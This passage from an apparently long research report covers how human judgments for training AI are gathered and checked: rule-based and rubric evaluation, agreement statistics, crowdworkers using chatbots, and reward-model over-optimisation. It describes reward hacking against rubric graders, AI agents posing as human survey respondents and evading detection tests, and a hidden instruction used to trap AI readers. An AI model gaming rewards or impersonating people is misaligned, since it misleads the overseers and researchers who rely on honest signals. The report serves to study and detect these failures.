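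To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In half of them, people tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule, and in the other half they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two other evaluators judged each conversation against each rule. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.37 on whether the chatbot had said anything harmful, and 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether it had broken any of them. Specific labels also made better training data. A classifier that considered each rule separately detected violations better than one trained only on whether a conversation was safe, even when it was trained on half as many conversations.

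Checking specific rules takes more work per conversation. To avoid tiring people, the researchers gave each evaluator at most five rules per conversation, so a full check needed several people. Specific rules also miss harms that nobody anticipated. People who were free to look for any harm found at least 19 conversations with problems that no specific rule covered. A general question is therefore still worth asking occasionally to find new rules.

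The developers also had to combine the rules with evaluators' preferences. When Sparrow chose among several possible replies, it used this score:

score = P × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the estimated probability that evaluators would prefer the reply to an average one, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one rule. Taking the nth root keeps the score from shrinking as developers add rules, but it also reduces each rule's effect on the score. Suppose a reply has only a 10% chance of following one of 23 rules and certainly follows the other 22. The rule part of the score is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. If evaluators would prefer this reply to an average one 56% of the time, it scores 0.51, higher than the 0.50 for an average reply that follows every rule. Developers who consider a rule absolute should reject any reply that probably breaks it, whatever its other scores.

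The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people deliberately tried to make it do so. It improved on most rules but not on those about stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that one reason was a shortage of data, because they had limited the work on upsetting topics to protect evaluators. They also point out that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules and may have chosen replies that broke them.

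### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

A rubric gives each request its own list of criteria. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

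Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things a response shouldn't do. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a response meets. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible points

If the desirable criteria total 20 points, a response that earns 14 but loses 6 for undesirable behavior scores 8/20, or 40%. Points for completeness can therefore make up for a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.

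Physicians often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 of the physicians made using 34 shared criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so pairs agreed about 77.5% of the time. But physicians answered "met" 77% of the time overall, and two people who did that at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). After the correction for chance used earlier, agreement is only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% from HealthBench's own analysis, which probably uses a different measure. By that measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

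Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself had no settled answer. Adding a patient's age or current medication to a test conversation may therefore reduce disagreement more than rewriting the criteria, although missing context explains only a small part of it.

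### Training on rubric scores

Developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards, with a language model checking responses against the criteria. This lets them use reinforcement learning on questions that have no single correct answer, and people can read exactly what the reward is for. But the AI grader may give a response credit it hasn't earned, or the rubric may leave out something important.

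In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems by training a small model on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models not used in training checked the results. For criteria on which the trained model had just started to earn credit, the researchers measured the share of that credit that all three checkers rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training, while with the stronger grader it stayed between 15% and 21%.

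The graders made three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, assumed a response included something it didn't, or accepted a vaguely related point. The rubric's writer is partly to blame for the first kind, because a criterion that requires both a drug's name and its dose should be two criteria.

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. The medical model trained with the strong grader beat the original model on 85.8% of questions when judges used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by about 1 point for completeness, but fell by 0.9 for factual accuracy, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 for overall quality. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was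 for being correct or avoiding a fault. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so this doesn't prove that people would have preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't train on a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. But the explanation is plausible, because it's much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this problem rubric exploitation and treats it as a general weakness of the method.

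One warning sign is a training score that rises faster than an independent one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which, every 20 training steps, the usual grader and a stronger one from another developer score the model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Researchers should also have people compare some of the answers without seeing the rubric, since two graders with the same rubric will both miss whatever it leaves out.

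### Passages, criticisms and confidence

Having evaluators mark passages helps most when a long answer is largely right. A low rating for a ten-sentence answer doesn't show which sentence was wrong, so training discourages all ten. If the evaluator marks the false sentence, training can penalise only that sentence. Wu and colleagues trained a model this way in 2023, using separate scores for parts of an answer. The method works poorly for omissions, because an evaluator can't highlight a missing warning.

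A written criticism can point out the missing warning and explain how to add it. In the video-captioning project described earlier, each criticism also produced a comparison between the corrected caption and the faulty draft. But criticisms are slow to write, and they are hard to add up because one person may list five trivial faults and another a single fatal one. AI systems can also write criticisms, usually to help a human evaluator.

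Stated confidence distinguishes a close call from an obvious one. If an evaluator is 75% sure that A is better, researchers can train the reward model to predict a probability of 75% instead of 100%. However, low confidence doesn't show whether the evaluator thinks the answers are equally good or doesn't understand them. Stated confidence is also only useful if it matches people's accuracy, which it didn't in the first sandwiching experiment. Researchers can also weight judgments by confidence, once they have checked it against known answers.

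### Breaking a large task into small choices

All these forms require evaluators to judge something the model has already produced. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* proposes asking for many small decisions before the model does the main work. Someone who wants a website but knows little about software may be unable to judge a long technical specification, but can probably say whether visitors should need an account. The method has four steps:

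1. The model divides the request into topics and subtopics, such as the rules for displaying content.
2. For each subtopic, it asks the user to choose or rank a few options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know."
3. It summarises the answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them.
4. When no topics remain, it writes the specification.

The researchers prepared 37 test cases from real websites, each with a list of requirements for the finished document. In the main test, language models replaced both the non-expert and the expert. One model played the user and was given the requirements, and another checked how many of them the document met. The table shows the average share of requirements met.

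| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's gain over an ordinary conversation (from 0.359 to 0.554). But Gemini did better with no conversation than with an ordinary one, and its gain over no conversation is about 19%. Claude's gain over no conversation was only 2 percentage points.

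The evidence from people is thin. One hired non-expert worked through 10 cases with GPT-5, and the documents met more of the requirements as the person answered more questions. The researchers supplied those requirements, while real users often haven't decided what they want. The researchers warn that an early misunderstanding could influence all the later questions, and say the method isn't meant for safety-critical work.

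The answers can also serve as a training signal. The researchers trained the model that asks the questions to get fewer "don't care" replies, again with simulated users. This raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward for the quality of the document raised it to 0.559. One risk is that a model could earn the reward for fewer "don't care" replies by avoiding subjects that bore people, such as password security.

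### Wording, order and layout

Survey researchers have long known that the design of a question affects the answers. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, apply this to labeling. They describe an experiment that used five screen designs for the same task. The screen design alone caused modest differences in the labels and in the models trained on them. Depending on the design, evaluators labeled between 52% and 59% of items as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. The models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 80% on offensive language and from 68% to 70% on hate speech.

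The order of items matters because people judge each one partly against the one before it. A mildly rude message may seem harmless after a vicious one, or it may seem worse because the evaluator is still thinking about the vicious one. Evaluators also get tired and judge later items less carefully. Eckman and colleagues recommend a different random order for each evaluator, so that the same items don't always come last.

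The order of questions about a single item also matters. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who checked for specific errors before giving an overall rating gave those errors more weight than people who only gave a rating. If researchers want an unprompted opinion, they should ask for the overall rating first or get it from a separate group. If they want evaluators to consider accuracy, they can ask about it first, but they should report that they did.

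Answer options can encourage shortcuts. People tend to favour the first option and to agree with whatever a question suggests, so it helps to randomise the order of the two outputs and to ask "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Is answer A more accurate?" Sparrow's developers worried that evaluators would habitually pick the reply with web evidence, or the one without it, so in their main evaluation they showed three replies, including one baseline that always gave evidence and another that never did.

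Pre-filled answers save time but can lead people to accept a machine's mistake. In one experiment, evaluators saw a table of a company's carbon emissions and had to confirm or correct a figure that an AI system had taken from it. In the example Eckman and colleagues give, the figure in the table is 533 and the AI's is 523, a difference that is easy to miss. Asking people to enter the number before they see the suggestion takes longer but keeps their reading independent.

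The survey researchers also recommend putting definitions on the screen rather than behind a link, and asking about one thing at a time. They advise recording how long each item takes, which helps in setting a time limit. A short limit makes sense when the experiment is meant to stop people from reading everything, as in the sandwiching test with long stories. Otherwise it will probably push evaluators toward qualities they can judge at a glance, such as tone and length. Researchers can run a pilot without a limit, see how long careful evaluators need, and set the limit well above that.

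### One pair of answers, three verdicts

In an invented example, a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day and whether it's safe to add a cold remedy. Answer A is long and confident. It gives the correct limit and several useful precautions, but says any cold remedy is safe to add. Answer B gives the limit in one sentence and warns in another that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, which counts toward the total.

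An evaluator who compares the two notices that they contradict each other, looks up the ingredients of a cold remedy, and chooses B.

For the ratings, two people each see one answer. The first finds A thorough, has no reason to suspect the claim about cold remedies, and gives it 4 out of 5. The second finds B correct but brief and also gives it 4, so the answers tie.

A physician has written a rubric for the question:

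| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit of 4 grams in 24 hours | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | 5 | No | Yes |
| Says to wait at least four hours between doses | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says who may need a lower dose | 3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 | Yes | No |
| Total | 18 | 13 (72%) | 10 (56%) |

Answer A, the dangerous one, scores higher than B under this rubric. A 10-point penalty for saying that any cold remedy is safe would reduce A's score to 3 points, or 17%, and B would win. But the physician would have had to think of that mistake before seeing the answer that contained it.

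## Checking the quality of the judgments

A good rubric doesn't help if evaluators misread it or choose without reading the answers. Researchers need to catch these problems while judgments are still coming in, so that they can correct a misunderstanding or replace bad work before training on it.

### Checks to run during collection

A gold item is a test item with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary work so that evaluators can't tell it apart. Gold items measure accuracy directly, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If an evaluator gets 16 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is roughly 58% to 92%. If one item in 20 is gold, an evaluator has to make 400 judgments to complete 20 gold items. Early in a project, gold items will only reveal serious problems, such as an evaluator who is guessing.

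The content of gold items also determines which problems they can detect. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, gave each survey participant ten questions and one control question, and dropped the six of 86 participants who failed the control. Like the screening questions described earlier, such a control detects inattention but not poor judgment. To find out whether a confident tone sways evaluators, researchers need gold items in which the confident answer is false. The correct answers to gold items should come from experts or from a source that settles the question, because a consensus among evaluators may include their shared mistakes.

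Repeated items show whether evaluators agree with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave annotators five questions twice and later discarded one of each pair of answers at random. Five repeats are too few to compare individuals, since someone who matches their own answer on four of the five could have a long-run consistency between 38% and 96%. Self-consistency is still useful to measure because it limits how much evaluators can be expected to agree with each other. If evaluators contradict themselves on 20% of comparisons through random slips, even two people with identical opinions will agree only about 80% of the time.

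Overlap means giving some items to more than one evaluator. The two annotators for *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of language models on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, divided the models' answers between them, and each then reviewed 135 answers from the other's share. This covered only about 6% of the answers, but they chose the sample to include every article of the declaration, every model, and at least a third misaligned answers.

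Timing each item shows which verdicts were made too quickly. At 250 words a minute, two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read, so an evaluator who chooses after 20 seconds can't have read both. It helps to compare each evaluator's pace with their usual pace as well as with the group's, because a sudden change may mean that they are tired or have found a shortcut.

Researchers should also track each evaluator's share of the data, since a few prolific evaluators can outweigh dozens of others. If one person supplies 30% of the comparisons, researchers can repeat the main analysis without that person's work to see whether the conclusion depends on one evaluator's habits.

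### Agreement beyond chance

Luck produces a lot of agreement when two people both give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa makes the correction for chance used earlier:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 outputs, and each calls 90 of them acceptable. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "acceptable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "unacceptable" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree by chance 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 84 outputs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.11.

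| | Second evaluator: acceptable | Second evaluator: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: acceptable | 82 | 8 |
| First evaluator: unacceptable | 8 | 2 |

Of the 18 outputs that at least one evaluator rejected, both rejected only two. For a project trying to find unacceptable outputs, 0.11 is a fairer summary of their agreement than 84%.

A low kappa can also mean that the sample contained too little variety. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents' work. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067, because they marked nearly every item "correct" and chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. The experts may have been excellent, but the sample had too few errors to tell. For the same reason, the language model's 95.7%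 agreement with the experts is weak evidence that it can replace them.

Some researchers therefore also report PABAK, a version of kappa that treats all verdicts as equally common. For the invented pair above, it is 2 × 0.84 − 1, or 0.68, which would hide the problem. Reporting agreement for each verdict is more informative. When one evaluator said "acceptable", the other agreed 91% of the time (82 of 90), but when one said "unacceptable", the other agreed only 20% of the time (2 of 10). Researchers can also include extra items from the rare category, as the *UDHRBench* annotators did, though kappa then describes the enriched sample rather than the ordinary work.

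Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two evaluators, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone judges every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when people judge different items. On an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, a weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. The common quadratic weighting penalises a gap of two points four times as heavily as a gap of one.

### How often evaluators agree in practice

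InstructGPT's agreement rates are a common reference point. The screened contractors who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another about summaries. Contractors OpenAI hired without screening agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

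Some newer projects report much higher figures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons on general, scientific, programming and multilingual tasks, has a weighted kappa of 0.89. But in *What Users Cannot See*, two experts who agreed well on how much an AI response soothed the user reached only 0.40 on a quality called endorsement. With 60 responses, the true value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

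| Judgments | Evaluators | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Screened contractors | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
| InstructGPT comparisons | Unscreened contractors | 77.3% | about 0.55 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Annotators, some of them specialists | – | 0.89 (weighted) |
| *UDHRBench* | The two people who wrote the questions | 81.9% | 0.80 (weighted) |
| *What Users Cannot See*, endorsement | Two experts | – | 0.40 (weighted) |

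These numbers don't show that evaluators have become more reliable since 2022. Weighted kappas give credit for near misses, unlike the InstructGPT figures. The *UDHRBench* annotators had also written the questions, so they probably understood the labels better than outsiders would. A project can also raise its agreement figure by first discarding ratings that disagree, so it is worth checking for this in any dataset with very high agreement.

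*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a kappa of 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, and some tasks are too subjective to meet them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* instead compares crowdworkers and an AI judge against the level of agreement among experts. The experts' median kappa was 0.58 across 21 narrow questions about empathic messages. The AI judge tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67). For crowdworkers the correlation was only 0.17, so their differences from the experts can't have come mainly from questions the experts found hard.

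### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Suppose three evaluators are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

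Any two evaluators in the first group agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while those in the second always agree. A researcher who chose between the groups by agreement rate would pick the second, even though its majority verdict is less accurate.

In real groups, evaluators' errors are usually partly shared and partly independent. Suppose one item in five contains a trick that fools everyone, and on the other items each person is independently right 87.5% of the time, which again makes 70% overall. A majority of three would be right about 77% of the time, and adding more evaluators could never raise that above 80%. If each evaluator were still right 70% of the time but their errors were fully independent, a majority of eleven would be right 92% of the time.

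To save money, researchers often send only the disputed items to an expert. This misses the trick items, because nobody disagrees about them. It's worth having an expert check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts too.

### Estimating each evaluator's error rates

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate evaluators' error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. The calculation needs several judgments per item and works like this:

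1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each evaluator's verdicts with the provisional answers. This gives separate error rates for each kind of item, such as how often someone accepts an unacceptable output and how often they reject an acceptable one.
3. Work out the probability of each possible answer again, giving more weight to evaluators with low error rates and allowing for each person's tendencies.
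4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose evaluator A accepts 40% of unacceptable outputs but rejects only 5% of acceptable ones. A therefore rejects unacceptable outputs 12 times as often as acceptable ones (60% against 5%). Evaluators B and C are right 70% of the time on both kinds. When both kinds are equally common and A rejects an output that B and C accept, the odds that it is unacceptable are 12 × (3/7)², or about 2.2 to 1. If only one output in ten is unacceptable, the odds are about 4 to 1 that B and C are right.

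The method assumes that, given an item's correct answer, one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption fails if two of three evaluators both prefer longer answers. They will often agree, the calculation will treat their agreement as accuracy, and the third evaluator, who checks the facts, will get the highest estimated error rate. Hard items cause the same problem because evaluators tend to get them wrong together. Gold items help if the researchers fix their answers in the calculation, so that a shared mistake on those items can't be treated as the correct answer.

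### Pooling and confidence

Stated confidence can change the result when researchers combine verdicts. Suppose one evaluator is 90% sure that A is better, and two others are each 70% sure that B is. If all three judge independently and their confidence matches their accuracy, the first verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two together give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, for B. A wins even though more evaluators chose B. But if people who say 90% are right only 60% of the time, the first evaluator's odds are just 1.5 to 1, and B wins.

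Whether any of this makes a trained model better is unknown. AISI lists it among the open questions in its research agenda:

- Would alignment improve if training gave less weight to choices that evaluators felt unsure about, or to evaluators whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy?
- Would it improve if researchers pooled several evaluators' confidence-weighted answers?
- Should evaluators discuss their preferences before they rate? The agenda cites research in which discussion had a large effect on a group's accuracy.
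- Does more time to reflect help enough to make up for the smaller number of judgments?

On the last question, AISI notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on very easy items and on very hard ones, where extra thought is unlikely to help. It asks whether people do this when they judge AI outputs and whether they can learn to.

AISI poses these questions for models that know more than their evaluators. Pooling is probably least useful with such models, because a mistake that requires expertise to spot may fool every non-expert in the pool. Averaging can also make comparisons with AI judges misleading. *What Users Cannot See* points out that the average of two experts' judgments is less noisy than either expert's alone, so an AI judge can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other, even if it judges no better than they do.

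### When to keep disagreement

All these methods assume that each item has one correct answer. Some tasks don't, and combining the verdicts on them discards information. Kraus and Kroll adopt a scale from earlier research on labeling. One end covers observable facts, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, where any disagreement is a mistake. The middle covers tasks that instructions can define well but where some cases remain ambiguous, such as saying what a blurry image shows. The other end covers judgments that draw on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as whether a remark is sexist.

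Detailed rules can produce agreement even on tasks like the last one, but they can also make the labels less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll repeat a story about researchers at UCLA who classified television shows by how violent they were and worked hard to make their labelers agree. The labelers did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime.

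Evaluators make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks too, so researchers shouldn't treat every disagreement as a difference of values. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one. If many of the 40% change their minds when they see the same pair again, at least part of the split is random error. If their reasons show that they misread the blunt reply, clearer instructions may remove the disagreement. If everyone agrees once told that the user had asked for frank criticism, the problem was missing context. But if both groups understand the replies, answer consistently and simply want different things, the 60–40 split is the result, and a majority vote would discard the preferences of 40% of the evaluators.

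If researchers keep every verdict and record who gave it, they can test how well a model predicts the whole distribution of answers, using a measure such as cross-entropy instead of a count of correct labels. Reporting the split by group also matters, because a reward model that learns only the overall 60–40 preference gives the two replies similar scores, just as it would if everyone were nearly indifferent.

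Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how easily this is overlooked. A technology company had to choose between two filters for questions to a chatbot. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because one flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052. Eighty people then judged 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (an alpha of 0.21), but the researchers averaged their answers and recommended the stricter filter. The survey asked whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response, which is different from asking whether the chatbot should refuse to answer it.

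### Evaluators who use AI to do the task

In June 2023, for their paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before such tools existed, then applied it to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled between 33% and 46% of them as AI-generated, depending on how strictly they set it.

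Keystroke records supported the estimate. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original, the classifier flagged 10 as artificial. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. However, the sample was small, and summarising is an obvious task to give to a chatbot.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), a follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 161 workers used AI to summarize abstracts. Asking workers afterwards was a poor check, because only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. The AI-generated summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms, which was the study's measure of quality, but they were more alike.

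The similarity of chatbot answers is a particular problem for alignment experiments. If several evaluators paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot, their agreement will rise and their errors will become correlated, so the usual statistics will improve as the data get worse. Gold items won't necessarily expose these evaluators either, because the chatbot may answer them correctly. In a study of non-experts, a participant who suddenly scores like a specialist may be using a chatbot.

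The 2023 workers still had to copy the text themselves, but by 2025 an AI agent could take a whole survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It gave answers consistent with an invented age, income and level of education, moved the mouse like a person, and typed with plausible mistakes. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

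Westwood showed what is possible but couldn't measure how often it happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues came closer in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched in person. Five tests caught many agents and almost no people, and ordinary attention checks weren't among them. They then used these five tests on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one, which wasn't clearly different from the 2.4% who failed in person. On Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, 41% failed. The other five platforms ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%.

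These rates may include people who pasted text or looked things up. They may also miss people who do the survey themselves but ask a chatbot for help. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and it's probably the more common one among evaluators. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Not all of them were using AI, but one response was apparently written by AI, since it said its writer didn't experience confusion the way humans do.

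### Which countermeasures still work

| Measure | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recording typing and pasting | Flagged every fully autonomous commercial agent and none of the 211 people Zhang and colleagues watched | Nothing to record when the answer is a click |
| Questions that AI finds easy and people find hard | Caught some respondents whom the typing test had missed | Agents may learn to feign ignorance |
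| Hidden instructions that only software can read | Also caught respondents whom the other tests had missed | Screen readers may read them aloud to blind participants, and newer agents may ignore them |
| Asking people directly not to use AI, and showing the text as an image | Cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9% in the Prolific follow-up | Current models can read images |
| Live video sessions | The strongest verification, according to Rilla and colleagues | Researchers' time, and participants' privacy |

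In the Prolific follow-up, asking workers directly not to use AI reduced their use of it, while asking them to summarise "in your own words" made no clear difference. Blocking copy and paste also reduced AI use, but it removed one of the best clues to who was still using it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* avoided this trade-off by blocking pasting and recording the attempts. The study also included hidden white-on-white text telling the reader to name hazelnut as their favourite ice cream, and excluded anyone who did.

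Response times are less reliable. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found several participants in a reaction-time experiment whose results looked more like a simple computer simulation than human data. The experiment had only 39 participants, and the researchers had no proof that any were bots, but it would be unwise to accept a judgment as human just because it took a plausible amount of time.

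For comparisons, researchers can ask for a short typed reason on some items, so that the typing test has something to measure. They should also vary their tests. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that none of the tests detected, although it didn't attempt the reCAPTCHA test. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so using it would have lost money. But a specialist evaluator may earn $100 an hour, and at that rate a few minutes' pay would cover the agent's cost.

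No test is accurate enough to justify accusing someone who fails it. If 2.4% of honest people fail a test and 6% of all participants fail it, as on Prolific, about four in ten of those who fail could be honest. Researchers can exclude doubtful data from the analysis, under rules they set in advance, and still pay the people who provided it.

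## How evaluator errors reach the trained model

Some wrong judgments will remain after researchers exclude doubtful data. The effect of these errors on the trained model depends on whether they are random or systematic.

### Flipped labels and missed mistakes

Suppose 90% of evaluators prefer answer A to answer B, but misclicks flip 20% of their labels at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward gap between the answers shrinks from ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.2, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The gap is still positive, so training still favours A. With enough data, researchers will still find that people prefer A, but they need about three times as many comparisons to be as sure as they would be without the misclicks.

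Random errors aren't harmless, though. With a fifth of the labels flipped, even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 80% of comparisons, so no reward gap can exceed ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. A reply that nobody would choose therefore scores only a little below one that 10% of people would choose. If gold items give a good estimate of the flip rate e, researchers can correct for it:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

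With an observed share of 74% and e = 0.2, this gives the original 90%.

Systematic evaluator errors can make the training signal favor the worse answer. Suppose evaluators compare a correct, plain answer with a wrong but polished one. They notice the mistake with probability d, in which case they choose the correct answer. If they miss it, they choose the polished answer 80% of the time. The wrong answer's share of the votes is then 0.8 × (1 − d), which is more than half whenever d is below 0.375.

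| Chance of noticing the mistake (d) | Share choosing the wrong answer | Reward gap in favour of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 20% | 64% | +0.58 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 80% | 16% | −1.66 |

Collecting more judgments doesn't change these shares. Raising d from 20% to 50% puts the correct answer ahead without a single extra label.

The value of d depends partly on the answer's tone. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed a much larger share of the factual errors in authoritative answers than in cautious ones.

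Researchers can also try to make the polish less attractive. If evaluators who missed the mistake chose the polished answer only 60% of the time, it would win only when d was below about 17%. Rewriting both answers in the same plain style before the comparison might help, as long as the rewriting doesn't add or remove mistakes.

### How training finds what evaluators miss

A reward model that favours polished mistakes would do little damage if the trained model rarely made them. But training makes them more common. If β is the strength of the KL penalty and training reaches its best possible result, the probability of each output is proportional to

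original probability × exp(reward / β)

In an invented example, a model answers correctly 70% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 25% of the time, and gives a polished answer with a hidden mistake 5% of the time. Evaluators prefer the correct answer to the obviously wrong one 90% of the time. They never notice the hidden mistake, so they prefer the polished answer to the correct one 80% of the time. If the correct answer has a reward of 0, the obviously wrong answer has a reward of −2.2 and the polished answer has a reward of +1.39. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

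| | Correct | Obvious mistake | Hidden mistake | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | −0.48 |
| β = 2 | 79% | 9% | 11% | −0.05 |
| β = 1 | 75% | 3% | 22% | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 47% | 0.2% | 53% | 0.73 |
| β = 0.25 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 1.31 |

Light training helps because it mostly removes obvious mistakes, but with a weaker penalty, hidden mistakes replace correct answers. The average reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

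The remaining mistakes also become harder to catch. Before training, a sixth of the wrong answers contain a hidden mistake. At β = 1, 88% do, even though the model is right more often than before. All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Researchers call the decline reward-model over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human evaluators in 2020, when some training against their reward model improved the summaries but much more training made them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimised outputs against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Larger reward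 models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

That remedy has a limit, because the simulated evaluators in this experiment were right by definition. More comparisons can help a reward model predict what evaluators will choose, but they don't help when the evaluators choose wrongly. To detect those errors, researchers need some outputs with known answers at each stage of training. They should stop training when accuracy on those outputs begins to fall, regardless of the reward.

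### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

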